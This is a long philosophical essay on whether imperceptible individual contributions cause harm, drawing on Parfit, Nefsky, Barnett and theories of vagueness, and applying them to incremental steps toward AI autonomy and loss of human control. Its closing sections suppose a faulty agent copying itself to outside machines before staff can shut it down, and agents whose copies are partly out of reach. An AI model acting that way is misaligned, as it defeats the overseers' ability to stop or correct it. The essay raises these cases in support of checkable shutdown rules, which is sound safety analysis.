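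Existing systems for reporting AI incidents may be no better as a substitute for the victim's testimony. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), they assess incidents individually. One of the paper's test cases is the wave of sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, which peaked at about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. A single image might rate 2 or 3 for severity, while millions of them together reach 4 or 5. Someone rating the images one at a time could give each the same middling score and never record how severe the overall harm had become. European rules for banks and other financial firms avoid this problem by requiring the firms to group related computer failures that have the same root cause.

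The assumption that catastrophe is one event may also be wrong. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes harms that build up through many uses and decisions, perhaps without any single event that reveals the process. If people lost control of AI in that way, there might be no day on which even an honest, well-informed witness should have changed their answer.

Comparison with a third state is still useful in such a case, because it doesn't require anyone to find the decisive step. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A manager comparing each month with the last could easily dismiss a drop of about half an intervention a month, but the total fall since August was nearly 40 per cent. It may well have been harmless, since the agent's success rate on the staff's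 hardest tasks doubled over the same period and they may have had less to correct. But a manager who compared December with August would have had a reason to check whether it was.

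## Parfit's and Nefsky's accounts of why an unnoticeable contribution can be wrong

According to Kagan's argument, each torturer has only a chance of having made somebody's pain worse. Parfit's simpler reply is that every torturer did make it worse, by an amount too small for any victim to notice. Many philosophers can't believe that pain could get worse without the victim noticing, and some of them have looked for a reason against contributing that would hold even if the contribution changed nothing. Parfit proposed one such reason in 1984 but withdrew it four years later, and Nefsky has proposed another.

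### Harms too small to notice

Parfit pairs the Harmless Torturers with a case about helping, in which a thousand wounded men lie thirsty in the desert. A thousand altruists each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart. Somebody will drive the cart to the men and share the water equally. Each pint gives each man about half a millilitre more, too little for him to notice. If a benefit that nobody notices is no benefit, none of the altruists has a reason to pour in their pint.

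Parfit's argument against that conclusion, as Shrader-Frechette (1987) sets it out in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, starts with a hundred pints already in the cart. As the other nine hundred people add theirs, each man's ration rises from a tenth of a pint to a full pint. Parfit considers two claims:

A. Nobody's pain can get better or worse by an amount too small to notice.

B. "At least as bad as" is transitive for pains. If one pain is at least as bad as a second, and the second is at least as bad as a third, then the first is at least as bad as the third.

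Claim A implies that after each extra pint is added to the cart, a man's thirst is at least as bad as it was before. Together, A and B imply that his thirst after drinking a full pint is at least as bad as it was after a tenth of a pint, which is absurd. One of the claims must therefore be false, and Parfit rejects A.

Each pint then does every man a little good, and Parfit can judge an act by its total effect on everyone. *What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988), an unfinished and unpublished draft, extends this idea to pairs of cases that Parfit calls Glover Pairs, after the philosopher Jonathan Glover. In one case, each act has its whole effect on one person, while in the other, each act spreads the same total effect over many people. Parfit thinks the two are morally equivalent, so carrying your pint to one thirsty man is no better than pouring it into the cart. He allows that people may deserve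 different amounts of blame. A soldier who kills civilians with a bayonet shows a worse character than a bomber who knowingly kills them from above the clouds, though the soldier's act is no worse.

He also recommends the pairs as a way to correct for weak sympathy. When an act has small effects on many people, he suggests imagining the whole effect falling on one of them. Suppose a change to an AI agent leads each of a million users to spend one minute less per year checking what it did. Nobody would notice the lost minute, but the total is about 16,700 hours, as if one company went without eight full-time reviewers for a year. The comparison is fair only if a minute of checking is equally useful wherever it is lost, and Parfit warns that the effect of one more contribution may differ from the average effect. A reviewer probably finds less in the last minute of a careful review than in the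 first.

Like Kagan, Vance finds it absurd that pain, which is a feeling, could increase without anyone feeling it. He calls the idea an oxymoron and doubts that there are unnoticed harms of any kind. He thinks a Peeping Tom wrongs a victim who never finds out, but doesn't count this as harm.

Shrader-Frechette also rejects unfelt pain, but she thinks Parfit was wrong to treat pain as the model for all harm. Fallout from the Chernobyl explosion and gas from the Bhopal leak may have slightly damaged many people who felt nothing. A dose of insecticide can painlessly injure lung cells, and a laboratory could measure the injury. She also asks how anyone could know that "at least as bad as" is transitive for pains if people can be mistaken about their own. But this objection is about what we can know, and the relation might still be transitive even if people can't always tell how their own pains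 compare.

### Barnett's staircase

Barnett's argument for tiny benefits in *No Free Lunch* doesn't rely on people's reports of how they feel. He argues against what he calls No Small Improvement, the principle that adding or removing one drop of water can't make a thirsty person's suffering better or worse.

Ten thousand desert travellers each have an empty canteen that holds one pint, or ten thousand drops. We have 5,000 pints of water and share them out in whatever way relieves the most suffering. Then we take one drop from every canteen that has water in it. According to the principle, this makes nobody's suffering worse. Since no canteen holds more than a pint, at least 5,000 had water in them, and we now have at least half a pint to give to somebody who is still thirsty. That person is better off and nobody is worse off, so we hadn't relieved the most suffering after all.

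A defender of the principle can reply that suffering is too imprecise for there to be a best way of sharing the water. Barnett accepts that this reply avoids his first argument, so he gives a second one that doesn't assume there is a best way.

The travellers now find a staircase with ten thousand steps. The canteen on the first step holds one drop, the canteen on the second holds two, and so on up to a full pint at the top. One traveller stands on each step. Before they drink, the traveller at the bottom suggests moving to the top while everyone else moves down a step. The other 9,999 travellers would each lose one drop, and she would gain 9,999. By the principle, nobody would suffer more and she would suffer much less, so the total suffering would fall. But each step would still have one traveller and the same canteen, so if the travellers are perfect clones, the total can't change. The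 principle must therefore be false, and a single drop can make a difference.

This argument avoids Nefsky's objections to Kagan's proof because it doesn't move through a series of neighbouring states or rely on what people say about their pain. Barnett concludes that the travellers will suffer more if you keep your pint, but the staircase proves slightly less than that. At least one of the travellers who moved down must be worse off, though one lost drop could have mattered a great deal and the others not at all. In the original case, where everyone receives the same ration, the drop you withhold might therefore come at a level where it changes nothing. The staircase shows that some drop counts, which is enough for Kagan's "I might", but Parfit needs every drop to count.

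Barnett also uses a staircase to test the attractive idea that help matters less when it is spread thinly. He adds a traveller and puts an empty canteen below the first step. The travellers could stand in alphabetical order, with Aaron at the top and Zoe at the bottom, or Zoe could go to the top and everyone else move down one. If concentrated help matters more, the second arrangement is better, because it gives Zoe a whole pint and takes only a drop from each of the others. Yet the two outcomes differ only in who stands where. Anyone who rejects Parfit's view of Glover Pairs has to explain why that difference should matter. Barnett finds one possible explanation in Alex Voorhoeve's view that a very weak claim to help may not count at all against a very strong one.

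### Why Parfit gave up the appeal to the group

Under the group principle that Parfit preferred in 1984, an act is wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, asks what makes an act part of the set. A torturer could argue that because his turn of the dial made no difference, it isn't one of the acts that together harmed the victim. Parfit had offered further principles to settle which acts belong, but in 1986 he admitted that they left out the acts he was trying to condemn.

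In the 1988 draft, Parfit abandoned the whole approach. He had earlier listed ignoring what people together do as one of the mistakes in moral mathematics, but he now wrote that "the mistake was mine". He thought that, as far as morality depends on consequences, it is enough to consider the effects of single acts.

Parfit had wanted the group principle partly because of a case in which two men shoot him at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. Neither man shortened Parfit's life, so it had seemed that only what they did together could make their acts wrong. The draft distinguishes what a person ought to do given all the facts from what they ought to do given what they have reason to believe. If neither gunman knew about the other, each had every reason to think that he was killing someone, and this is enough to condemn him. If they agreed in advance to shoot, each man's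 agreement made the other more likely to shoot. If they made no agreement and there was any chance that one would hold back, the other couldn't make things worse by holding back too, and might save a life.

If one gunman is certain that the other will shoot, Parfit says any blame depends on the first gunman's motives, such as wanting to shield the other from sole responsibility for the death. Parfit is more lenient about pollution that is certain to do its full damage anyway, since a person who holds back may give something up for nothing.

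Parfit had also supported the group principle with coordination problems. In a case from the philosopher Donald Regan, you and I each choose between A and B without being able to talk. It is best if we both choose B, second best if we both choose A, and bad if we choose differently. If we both choose A, each of us has done the best we could given the other's choice, yet together we could have done better. Parfit had thought that this required judging the two of us together. In the draft he replies that people have to act on their predictions of each other. Both of us can see that B is the obvious choice, so each should expect the other to choose it and do the same.

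His third reason came from the case of a torturer acting alone. Parfit imagines that a torturer's innocent nephew visits on a day when the torturers are on holiday, and his uncle offers him a turn on the machine. If the nephew presses the button, the painful stimulus to each victim will increase by an imperceptible amount, just as it would on a working day. Many people think that pressing it would not be wrong. If they are right, the effects of a single press can't be what makes each torturer's act wrong on working days, because the effects are the same. Only the presence of the other torturers could explain why those acts are wrong.

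Parfit thinks the nephew would act wrongly, and he changes the story to show why. The nephew now finds the machines already half primed, as they would be if half the torturers had pressed their buttons. His uncle tells him not to worry, because lightning caused a short circuit and nobody else has come in. The uncle may be lying, in which case the nephew is acting with other people rather than alone. The victims suffer the same either way, and Parfit thinks the objection to pressing the button is the same too. Similarly, if there is already water in the cart, it can't matter to the next altruist whether other people poured it in or it dripped from a gutter.

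In notes for a section he hadn't yet written, Parfit adds that the group principle itself depends on the effects of single acts. If the cart is full, another pint makes a pint overflow, and the person who pours it does nothing for the wounded men. To exclude that person from the group of helpers, we have to ask whose pints had an effect. We also need to know each person's effect to judge how strong their reason to contribute is, because an equal share of the total may be far from what one more contribution would add. Parfit keeps the group only as an aid to feeling, a "moral microscope". A driver in Los Angeles who hasn't repaired his exhaust purifier may take that failure more seriously if he remembers that he and the other drivers are together making people ill.

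The comparison with lightning is the best part of the draft, but it won't persuade someone who thinks joining torturers is wrong in itself, since that person will say the lightning does matter. The draft also gives the least attention to the problem that most needs it. If pain can't get worse without being felt, and no press of the button has any chance of crossing a threshold, then the nephew does nothing to anybody. Parfit says he still believes in imperceptible pain but won't pursue the question there, because it involves the sorites paradox.

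### Helping without being decisive

Nefsky agrees that belonging to a group isn't enough. In Nefsky's example, two starving hikers reach a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars each and gives no change. Of the three people with them, one has a five-dollar bill, one has a ten-dollar bill and one has a quarter. The two bills buy three bars, and adding the quarter, for a total of $15.25, still buys only three. Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren have argued that people have a reason to contribute to the quantity that produces a good result, because this makes them participants in producing it. Their view implies that the person with the quarter has a moral reason to put it in. Nefsky thinks there is obviously no such reason, since the quarter is useless.

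So she needs a way to tell useful contributions from useless ones that doesn't come down to whether they make a difference. She offers one in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017). As Fanciullo sets it out, it applies to an act of some kind, X, that could be part of what causes an outcome, Y. The act could help to bring about Y if and only if three things are true when the person acts:

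1. Y might come about.
2. Y might fail to come about.
3. If Y fails, this might be at least partly because there were too few acts of kind X.

Nefsky's example of a useless cause is extra money in a parking meter. Somebody has already paid until six, when parking becomes free, but the driver adds more money. The police see a time later than six on the meter and don't write a ticket. The extra money is part of the reason they don't, but it is superfluous because there was never any chance of a ticket for lack of money in the meter.

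The pint of water is different because, when you pour it, nobody yet knows whether the men will get relief, and if they don't, the reason may be that too few pints were poured. Nefsky's example in *The Problem of Collective Impact* (2016) is a vote for Hillary Clinton. Nefsky suspects that many of Clinton's supporters didn't imagine their ballot would decide the result, but still thought they were doing something towards her victory. Nefsky thinks they had grasped something true.

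The reason to help is stronger when the outcome is more important and when the contribution is larger. Nefsky also thinks it plausible that the reason is strongest when the outcome is about as likely as not, and weaker when the outcome is nearly settled.

### Machines, slips and single drops

Fanciullo tests these conditions by replacing the other altruists. In his first case, a single machine will release either 9,999 pints into the cart or nothing, and you are as confident in the machine as you would have been in the altruists. Your pint seems pointless, since the men will have either plenty of water without it or almost none with it. Yet the case still meets the conditions, because the men might or might not get relief, and if they don't, a lack of water might be the reason. So if the conditions give you a reason to pour with the altruists, they seem to give you one here too.

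Nefsky could reply that machines don't act, so a machine that releases nothing isn't a shortage of acts. Fanciullo therefore imagines 9,999 machines, each as likely to release its one pint of water as an altruist would be. On this reply, you would have no reason to add your pint, even if everybody else on Earth were in the desert and would die without the water. He finds this hard to believe, since your pint has the same effect as it would if altruists held the others.

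In Fanciullo's last case the others are people again, but they don't care about the wounded men and intend to keep their water. The floor is slippery, and there is a good chance that enough of them will fall and spill their pints into the cart. Fanciullo counts these accidents as acts, so the conditions are met and you have your full reason to contribute. But he finds this case about as doubtful as the one with the 9,999 machines, whereas Nefsky's account treats the two in opposite ways. He suspects that if it matters who the other contributors are, it matters because of what they intend.

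He admits that these are appeals to intuition, and the account may survive them. It could drop the word "acts" and count every addition of water, whatever the source. You would then have a reason to pour alongside the 9,999 machines or the people slipping on the floor, which isn't hard to accept. The case of the single large machine would still need an answer. A defender might say that if the machine fails, the men lack its whole load, and there were never enough pints like yours available to replace it.

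One of Nefsky's objections to expected harm is that it sometimes gives only a weak reason, which a little inconvenience could outweigh. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, replies that the same is true of Nefsky's own account, which appeals to helping. In a large and complicated case such as factory farming, new laws or new kinds of food may do far more than shoppers can, and too few shoppers may give up meat in time. One shopper's reason then rests on a small chance of making a small contribution, much as it does on Kagan's account. Asker grants that helping has the one advantage of applying even when there are no thresholds.

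Asker's other criticism is about what counts as an act "of kind X". Nefsky objects that on Wieland and van Oeveren's view, a person could do their part by giving a single drop. But if X is "donating water", her own account also gives a reason to donate one drop. If X is "donating exactly one pint", somebody who gives nine-tenths of a pint does a different kind of act. Her vending machine example has the same problem. If X is "putting in money", the hikers might go hungry because too little money went in, and the useless quarter appears to pass the test unless she denies that it could be any part of the cause. Asker thinks the difficulty largely goes away if the reason is stronger for larger contributions, though this doesn't determine which acts are of the right kind.

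Nefsky answers neither critic in her December 2023 article. She says that what exactly makes a contribution useful is an open question, and that she doesn't want to take a stand on it. She still insists that an answer must show how the act could influence the outcome, but this requirement doesn't depend on her earlier account being right.

### The accounts applied to one autonomy step

Suppose a developer extends the longest unattended run of its agent from eight hours to nine. Under Parfit's argument from total effect, we should consider everything the extra hour changes, across all users, whether or not anyone notices. The dispute about unfelt pain hardly matters here. If reviewers can follow slightly less of what the agent does, they have lost something real even if it feels no different to them, just as a painless dose of insecticide does real damage. This loss isn't a catastrophe, but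 it could contribute to one.

The 1984 group principle is harder to apply, because it is unclear who is in the group. A company that lets software sort holiday photographs overnight has also allowed more unattended work, but it may have added nothing to the danger. Excluding that company requires looking at what its own step does, which is Parfit's later point. His lightning example is also relevant, because an agent may become able to work for longer either by a developer's choice or as an unplanned result of general training. In both cases, the next developer to drop a check adds the same amount to whatever danger is already there.

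On Nefsky's account, the outcome to bring about is avoiding catastrophe, and the helpful act is holding back from a step. The developer has a reason to hold back if catastrophe is neither certain nor ruled out, and if too little restraint might be part of why it happens. Anyone who takes the danger seriously will think these conditions hold for a great many steps. Asker's problem then returns, because the developer could respond to this reason by giving up a trivial feature it hardly wanted. Explaining why the ninth hour matters more than the trivial feature requires an estimate of how much each would contribute.

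### A risk that nobody has to feel

Shrader-Frechette thinks that the way out is to treat an increase in the risk of harm as an effect of the single act. She cites an estimate that one rad of radiation, an older unit of dose, causes about 0.0002 cancers. If 10,000 people each receive one rad, the expected number of cancers is

10,000 × 0.0002 = 2.

The dose is an increase in probability, so it is real even though nobody feels it. One can doubt that an unfelt pain exists, because pain is an experience, but this doubt doesn't apply to probabilities.

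She applies the same idea to the torturers. A press that causes no extra pain may still put the victim at greater risk, by bringing them closer to the point at which the next press will. This works only if torture has such thresholds, as Kagan says it does, and someone may press again. The risk of a catastrophe doesn't depend on a victim's sensations. If a thousand autonomy steps together raise its probability from 1 per cent to 11 per cent, the separate changes must average a hundredth of a percentage point, so they can't all be zero. This assumes that the probabilities are exact, but for AI they may be vague, like the number of grains needed to make a heap.

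An unfelt risk is also hard to prove afterwards. Shrader-Frechette reports that US nuclear tests between 1951 and 1962 exposed about 400,000 servicemen to fallout. Thousands of them or their survivors later claimed compensation, but courts had awarded it to only ten, because claimants struggled to prove that they had received enough separate exposures to cause the harm. When nobody could tell which manufacturer had supplied the drug diethylstilbestrol to which victim, however, a Michigan court made all the manufacturers pay according to their market share. Kagan would object that an equal share of the harm need not match what one act changed. But the manufacturers sold the same drug, so their sales fairly measured the risk each had imposed. Autonomy steps differ too much for a developer's market share to measure its contribution.

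## Whether there must be a step that makes the difference

If a probability rises from one exact figure to another over a thousand steps, at least one of the steps must raise it. Kagan's proof about the thousand switches uses similar reasoning. The victim starts comfortable and ends in agony, so some switch must change how the victim feels. In *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011), the main reply to Kagan, Nefsky denies that this follows when the harm has no exact boundary. Nefsky (2016) summarised the article in *Featured Philosop-her* as arguing that, in some cases, one person's act has no chance of making a difference. The expected harm of such an act is zero, even if many acts like it together have a terrible result.

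Nefsky doesn't want to excuse the torturers, and in her dissertation, *The Morality of Collective Harm*, she uses her account of helping to explain why there is reason not to act as they do. But if she is right about Kagan, expected harm can't always provide such a reason, and it might not provide one against some autonomy steps.

### What a changed answer shows

Nefsky accepts that the victim's answer to "are you in pain?" must change between two neighbouring switches, but denies that the feeling must change there too. Her objection, as Gunnemyr (2021) explains it in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, is that the pain grows in very fine steps while the victim has only two possible answers. If you ask a friend every second of an evening whether it is dark yet, the friend will switch from "no" to "yes" at some second, even though the sky looks the same as it did a second earlier.

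Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, imagines asking the victim after every switch whether the pain feels the same as it did at the last switch and whether the victim is in pain. At the crucial switch, the victim could answer that it feels the same and that it is now painful. Spiekermann sees no mistake in this. The victim knows that things have changed since the beginning, but can't say at which switch they changed. Similarly, people can notice that cold water has become lukewarm without having noticed any single rise in temperature.

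This is possible if "feels the same as" isn't transitive. The 40th switch may feel the same as the 41st, the 41st the same as the 42nd, and so on, while the 40th feels different from the 60th.

Chappell thinks this confuses two settings feeling the same with the victim being unable to tell them apart. He was commenting on a blog post, *Vagueness and Making a Difference*, in which Pummer supposed that neighbouring settings of the torture machine involve no difference in experience. Chappell calls this incoherent, because if every setting produced exactly the same experience as the next, the first and last settings would also produce the same experience. So at least one setting must feel different from the next, even if the victim can't tell any two neighbouring settings apart.

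It remains to be settled whether the moral importance of a state depends on how much it hurts or on whether the victim can tell it from the next one. A reader called Doug argued that it depends on whether the victim can tell, in a comment on Chappell's post *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013). He said that two people looking at nearly identical pictures have different experiences, but if they can't tell apart the pictures or how the pictures make them feel, it isn't clear that the difference matters. Chappell asked him to imagine someone so bad at introspection that even a large increase in pain wouldn't change what they reported. Doug granted that this was a good point, but suggested that a person might feel slightly more pain without suffering more, because they don't mind the extra.

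Chappell has the stronger argument here. A drug that erased the victim's memory after each switch would make every comparison impossible, but the torture would be just as bad. However, his argument shows only that some neighbouring states feel different. It doesn't rule out Doug's last suggestion, that two states may feel different without differing in suffering.

### Pain, baldness and heaps

Nefsky's more general complaint doesn't depend on what the victim reports. In the proof without the reports, Kagan assumes that a victim with no switches on is in no pain, and that one more switch never takes anyone from no pain into pain. It follows that a victim with a thousand switches on is in no pain. This is absurd, so Kagan rejects the second assumption. But the old argument about the heap has the same form, and the same method would prove that plucking one hair can make a man bald. A reductio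 proof refutes an assumption by deriving an absurdity from it, and Nefsky says Kagan is "giving a sorites argument as though it were a simple reductio proof".

When believable premises lead to an absurd conclusion, the fault need not lie in the premise that Kagan wants to drop. Gunnemyr mentions three philosophers who locate it elsewhere, and if any of them is right, Kagan's proof fails. Peter Unger accepted the conclusion and held that there are no heaps, which would mean that there are no extreme pains either. Bertrand Russell thought that arguments containing vague words are neither valid nor invalid. Michael Dummett concluded that the vague words themselves are incoherent.

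Spiekermann points out that someone can believe in imperceptible difference cases without these drastic remedies. Such a person claims only that neighbouring states feel alike. It follows that a victim who is in no pain at one switch is in no pain at the next only if feeling alike is transitive. So one can reject the premise that leads to the paradox and still hold that nobody could notice the effect of a single switch.

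Nefsky recommends starting from how these cases seem before we theorize about them, and it does seem that no single switch matters. But Gunnemyr observes that this leaves a stand-off. Nefsky has shown that Kagan's proof doesn't establish its conclusion, but the conclusion might still be true.

### A fishery without a tipping point

In Kagan's fishing village, somebody eventually takes a fish whose loss makes the population crash. Nefsky replies that there may be no such fish, because there may be no sharp boundary between a population that can replenish itself and one that can't, just as no particular hair separates the bald from the rest. The villagers would then destroy the population together, although no single catch triggered its collapse.

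Chappell asks what it would mean for the population's real ability to recover to be vague, and whether some fish would have an indeterminate number of offspring. He thinks only the label "healthy" is vague, because nobody has decided exactly when to stop applying it. As the villagers keep fishing, each fish they take, or every few fish, leaves the population a little less able to recover, which he calls a graded harm.

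Another reader, Pietro, suggested that each extra fish lowers the odds that the population will sustain itself. Chappell agreed that ordinary expected harm covers this. Suppose, with invented figures, that a stock of 5,000 fish has a 95 per cent chance of recovering and a stock of 3,000 has a 5 per cent chance. The 2,000 fish between them lower the chance by 90 percentage points, so each lowers it on average by

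90 ÷ 2,000 = 0.045 percentage points.

Nobody has to say at which fish the stock stopped being healthy in order to do this sum.

Chappell has a general argument for treating other cases in the same way. He argues that the world is precise in all fundamental respects and that only the words we use to describe it are vague. He concludes that what matters morally isn't vague, because it depends on the world and not on our descriptions. In *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), he calls the opposite view the "verbal vagueness fallacy". "Fallacy" is a confident word, since he had admitted in 2013 that his argument was not conclusive, and some philosophers think that things as well as words can have unclear boundaries.

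Doug offered a counterexample about fairness from Nefsky's article. Two people have an equal claim to millions of gallons of water, and somebody divides it equally except that one of them gets an extra drop. Doug thinks this is not unfair at all, because fairness requires only rough equality. Yet if somebody kept moving drops from one share to the other, the division would eventually be grossly unfair, and it is hard to believe that any one drop would make it so.

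Chappell is generally sceptical that fairness matters in itself. He suggests that if it does, exact equality might be the fairest division, and every drop of deviation would make the division very slightly less fair. Or there might be a sharp line between fair and unfair that nobody can locate. He finds such a line more plausible for moral properties than for baldness. Doug replies that moral properties could be vague even if the physical facts underlying them are exact.

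The fairness case is harder for Chappell than the fishery case. A fish population responds to its losses whatever anyone thinks of them, but people who care about fair shares mostly don't care about single drops of water. If every difference in shares affects fairness, however small, someone who received one molecule less than half of a reservoir has a tiny complaint. That is strange, but perhaps no stranger than the idea that drops which don't matter at all individually add up to an injustice.

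### The kilovolt meter

Nefsky also argues that even when something changes abruptly, the last small increase may not be what changed it. She imagines a meter that registers only whole kilovolts, and somebody raising the voltage one nanovolt, or a trillionth of a kilovolt, at a time. Once the voltage is within the meter's margin of error, the reading could jump from 0 to 1 at any moment, and she thinks the exact timing is most likely due to mechanical or environmental factors. So we can't say that the reading would have stayed at 0 without the last nanovolt. She thinks the same may be true of the torturers. If the victim's pain gets worse just after somebody flips a switch, something else might have triggered the change anyway.

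Chappell replies that she confuses the last increase in time with the increase without which the jump wouldn't have happened. Given the disturbances affecting the meter at the moment it jumps, there must be some lowest voltage at which it would jump. The actual voltage may already be higher than that, in which case, according to Chappell, some earlier increase was responsible.

This last claim needs the correction that Kagan made to his chicken example. Suppose that the increases are larger, so that about a thousand of them make a kilovolt. At a certain moment it takes 985 increases to make the meter jump, and there have been 988. If we take away any one of them, early or late, 987 remain and the meter still jumps. So no single increase made the difference, just as no single buyer did when 67 people bought chickens. Chappell has shown only that there is a threshold at each moment, even if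 disturbances keep moving it.

Kagan's argument about expected harm needs only that. Suppose the number of increases needed to make the meter jump at a given moment is equally likely to be any whole number from 981 to 1,000. The chance of a jump at that moment is then 7/20, or 35 per cent, with 987 increases and 8/20, or 40 per cent, with 988. Each increase in this range adds five percentage points, so the disturbances spread the risk over twenty increases without reducing it. Chappell makes a related point about overfishing in his 2021 post. A referee had told him that because luck affects whether a population recovers, there is no definite number of fish at which it fails. He answered that a number can depend on luck, and be impossible to know, without being indeterminate.

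Nefsky could still say there is no exact threshold even when every disturbance is held fixed. This is hard to believe about a meter and more plausible about pain, but if the claim is about pain, the argument again rests on the vagueness of pain and the meter adds nothing.

### Three theories of vagueness

Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, tries to end the stand-off by asking what the three leading theories of vagueness imply about the thousand switches. He separates two claims that Kagan's proof treats as one. The first is that the victim can't perceive any difference between one state and the next. The second is that if the victim isn't in pain in one state, the victim isn't in pain in the next. Gunnemyr argues that the second claim is false on all three theories.

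According to the epistemic view, every vague word has a sharp line. There is an exact number of grains at which a heap begins and an exact height at which people become tall, but nobody can find out what they are. One particular switch therefore takes the victim from not being in pain to being in pain. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that where the line falls depends on how people use the word. The epistemic view preserves ordinary logic, in which every statement is either true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), in its 2025 revision, notes that even supporters of the view find it counterintuitive. They also have to say that nobody can know how usage fixes the line, or even all the relevant facts about usage.

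A different theory adds a third truth value, "indefinite", for borderline cases. If 178 centimetres is a borderline height, it is neither true nor false that someone of that height is tall. Similarly, it might be indefinite whether the victim is in pain with 120 switches on. But somewhere in the row of states, "the victim is in pain" must still change from false to indefinite, and somewhere later from indefinite to true. The theory was meant to account for blurred boundaries, but it gives each vague word two sharp ones, and the encyclopedia reports the obvious objection that we have no more reason to believe in two than in one.

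Supervaluationists think a word is vague because people have never decided exactly where it stops applying. David Lewis gave the example of the Australian outback. Many pieces of land with slightly different borders could count as the outback, and nobody has tried to make one of them the official one. On this theory, a vague statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of drawing the line. A man of 198 centimetres is tall wherever the line is reasonably drawn. A man of 178 centimetres is tall if the line is at 175 but not if it is at 180, so it is neither true nor false that he is tall.

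The statement that some switch takes the victim from not being in pain to being in pain is true, because every acceptable way of drawing the line puts it between some pair of neighbouring switches. But different ways put it between different pairs, so no particular switch can truly be said to do this. Many people find it odd that there can be a cut-off without any particular point being the cut-off. Supporters accept this because the view lets them keep most of ordinary logic without believing in hidden lines.

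Gunnemyr also has an argument that doesn't depend on choosing a theory. To avoid the absurd conclusion, we have to deny that the victim starts without pain, deny that the victim ends in agony, give up some very basic rules of inference, or accept that a single switch can move someone from no pain to pain. Gunnemyr argues that the last option is the least bad. He admits that he can't rule out the views of Unger, Russell and Dummett, but thinks they have worse problems.

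### Lines that nobody can feel

So Kagan seems right that there is a threshold. But Gunnemyr thinks it may be the wrong kind, because it concerns when the word "pain" applies and need not correspond to anything the victim notices.

Suppose the epistemic view is correct and the hidden line falls at the 120th switch. Williamson says that natural divisions keep the meanings of some words steady. "Gold", for example, would still mean the same metal if people mistook fool's gold for it slightly more often. Vague words lack such divisions, so if people began to use "pain" a little more sparingly, the line might move to the 130th switch, even though the victim would feel exactly what they felt before. Gunnemyr imagines a victim who says at the 120th switch that they feel something but aren't sure whether to call it pain. That victim could cross the line without noticing any change.

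The two boundaries around "indefinite" have the same weakness. Supervaluationism has it even more plainly, as the philosopher Bertil Rolf pointed out. The theory makes it true that there is a sharp boundary between red and pink, though nobody looking at the colours would find one. Kagan assumes that only differences people can perceive matter morally. If that is right, crossing a line in the meaning of a word does no harm that matters morally, and a chance of crossing it adds nothing to expected harm.

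If Kagan left out the word "pain" and argued only from what the victim notices, he would have to assume that "can't be told apart from" is transitive, so that a victim who can't tell any state from the next also can't tell the first from the last. Most philosophers deny that it is transitive, although Diana Raffman and Delia Graff have defended the view. Gunnemyr compares pain states with Britpop bands. Oasis might be on a par with Blur, and Blur with Pulp, even though Pulp are better than Oasis.

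Kagan's comparison with a third state, such as the one with no switches on, avoids that problem. Gunnemyr replies that there may be no first state that definitely feels different from that third state. It may be unclear whether a state feels different, and also unclear where the unclear cases begin. He imagines a victim with three buttons marked "yes", "no" and "indeterminate". The victim presses "indeterminate" when asked whether the present state feels different from the beginning. The victim presses it again when asked whether that is indeterminate, and again for each further question about whether the previous answer is indeterminate.

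It is hard to know whether anybody's pain is like this, and Gunnemyr claims only that it might be. That possibility is enough to answer Kagan, who said that cases without a trigger are impossible. But a torturer could treat the expected harm of a switch as zero only if he were certain that this victim's pain has no trigger. If he thinks there is an even chance that Kagan is right, he should still count half of the expected harm that Kagan's view implies.

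Gunnemyr thinks it would be odd for the torturers' reasons to depend on the victim's nerves. Suppose experiments showed that some switch triggers noticeable pain in most people, but that a few people with a rare neural condition can't perceive a difference between any two neighbouring states. It would be strange if the torturers had a reason to spare the ordinary victims but no reason to spare those with the condition, who end the day in the same agony.

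In his thesis, Gunnemyr therefore gives up Kagan's assumption that unnoticeable harms don't count. He accepts Barnett's staircase argument. If moving the traveller at the bottom to the top reduced suffering, the travellers could repeat the move until all 10,000 were back where they started, and each move would have reduced their suffering even though nothing had changed overall. Erik Carlson and two colleagues have objected that the group's suffering might grow even if no member's does. Gunnemyr replies that the lost water would then matter to the group, so you would still have a reason to give your pint.

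Spiekermann keeps the assumption and changes what counts as an act's consequences. Suppose that the victim always notices two extra switches but never one. Each torturer's flip then belongs to many pairs that the victim would notice. If the other person in a pair might or might not flip a switch, Spiekermann says, the torturer and that person together add to expected harm. But if 999 switches are already on and nobody can turn them off, he thinks the last torturer is permitted to flip the remaining one. Many people will find that hard to accept, and anyone who believes that small harms are real doesn't have to accept it.

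### When "loss of human control" is the vague phrase

"Loss of human control" is at least as vague as "heap". People control an agent if it can do nothing without their approval, and they have lost control of it if they can no longer stop or correct it anywhere. Between these extremes, they might be able to stop it only after a day's work, or to switch off most of its copies but not all. Nobody has decided how much of this counts as losing control. So a developer may well be right that there is no identifiable autonomy step at which people lose control.

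But the step could still make something worse. When a commenter on Pummer's post suggested that the harm from climate change is vague, Chappell answered that each rise in temperature has precise effects on people's welfare, even if we can't predict them. He said that only the words used to describe the result, such as "catastrophe", were vague. Similarly, an agent takes a certain time to shut down and has a certain number of copies out of reach, whatever we call the situation. A developer who wants to know what a step changes should measure things like these.

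The fairness example is a better basis for doubt. Perhaps control matters only roughly, and nobody is worse off because an agent takes 41 minutes to shut down instead of 40. That depends on why the delay matters. Suppose that a faulty agent will copy itself to outside machines at some unknown moment, equally likely to be any of the first thousand minutes after the fault appears. If staff start shutting it down at once, each extra minute of delay adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance that they will be too late. This case has a trigger, even though the description of control is vague. But people may also value having a say in their own future for its own sake. Losing a very small part of that say might be like receiving one drop less than a fair share of water, and Nefsky's doubts about thresholds are harder to dismiss there. The distinction will matter more for gradual catastrophes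 than for sudden ones.

Gunnemyr's analysis also counts against promising to stop just short of "loss of control". If the phrase has a hidden boundary, a company could cross it without any sign that it had. A rule that staff must be able to stop every agent within ten minutes is somewhat arbitrary, since nine or eleven might work as well, but people can check whether the company has kept it.

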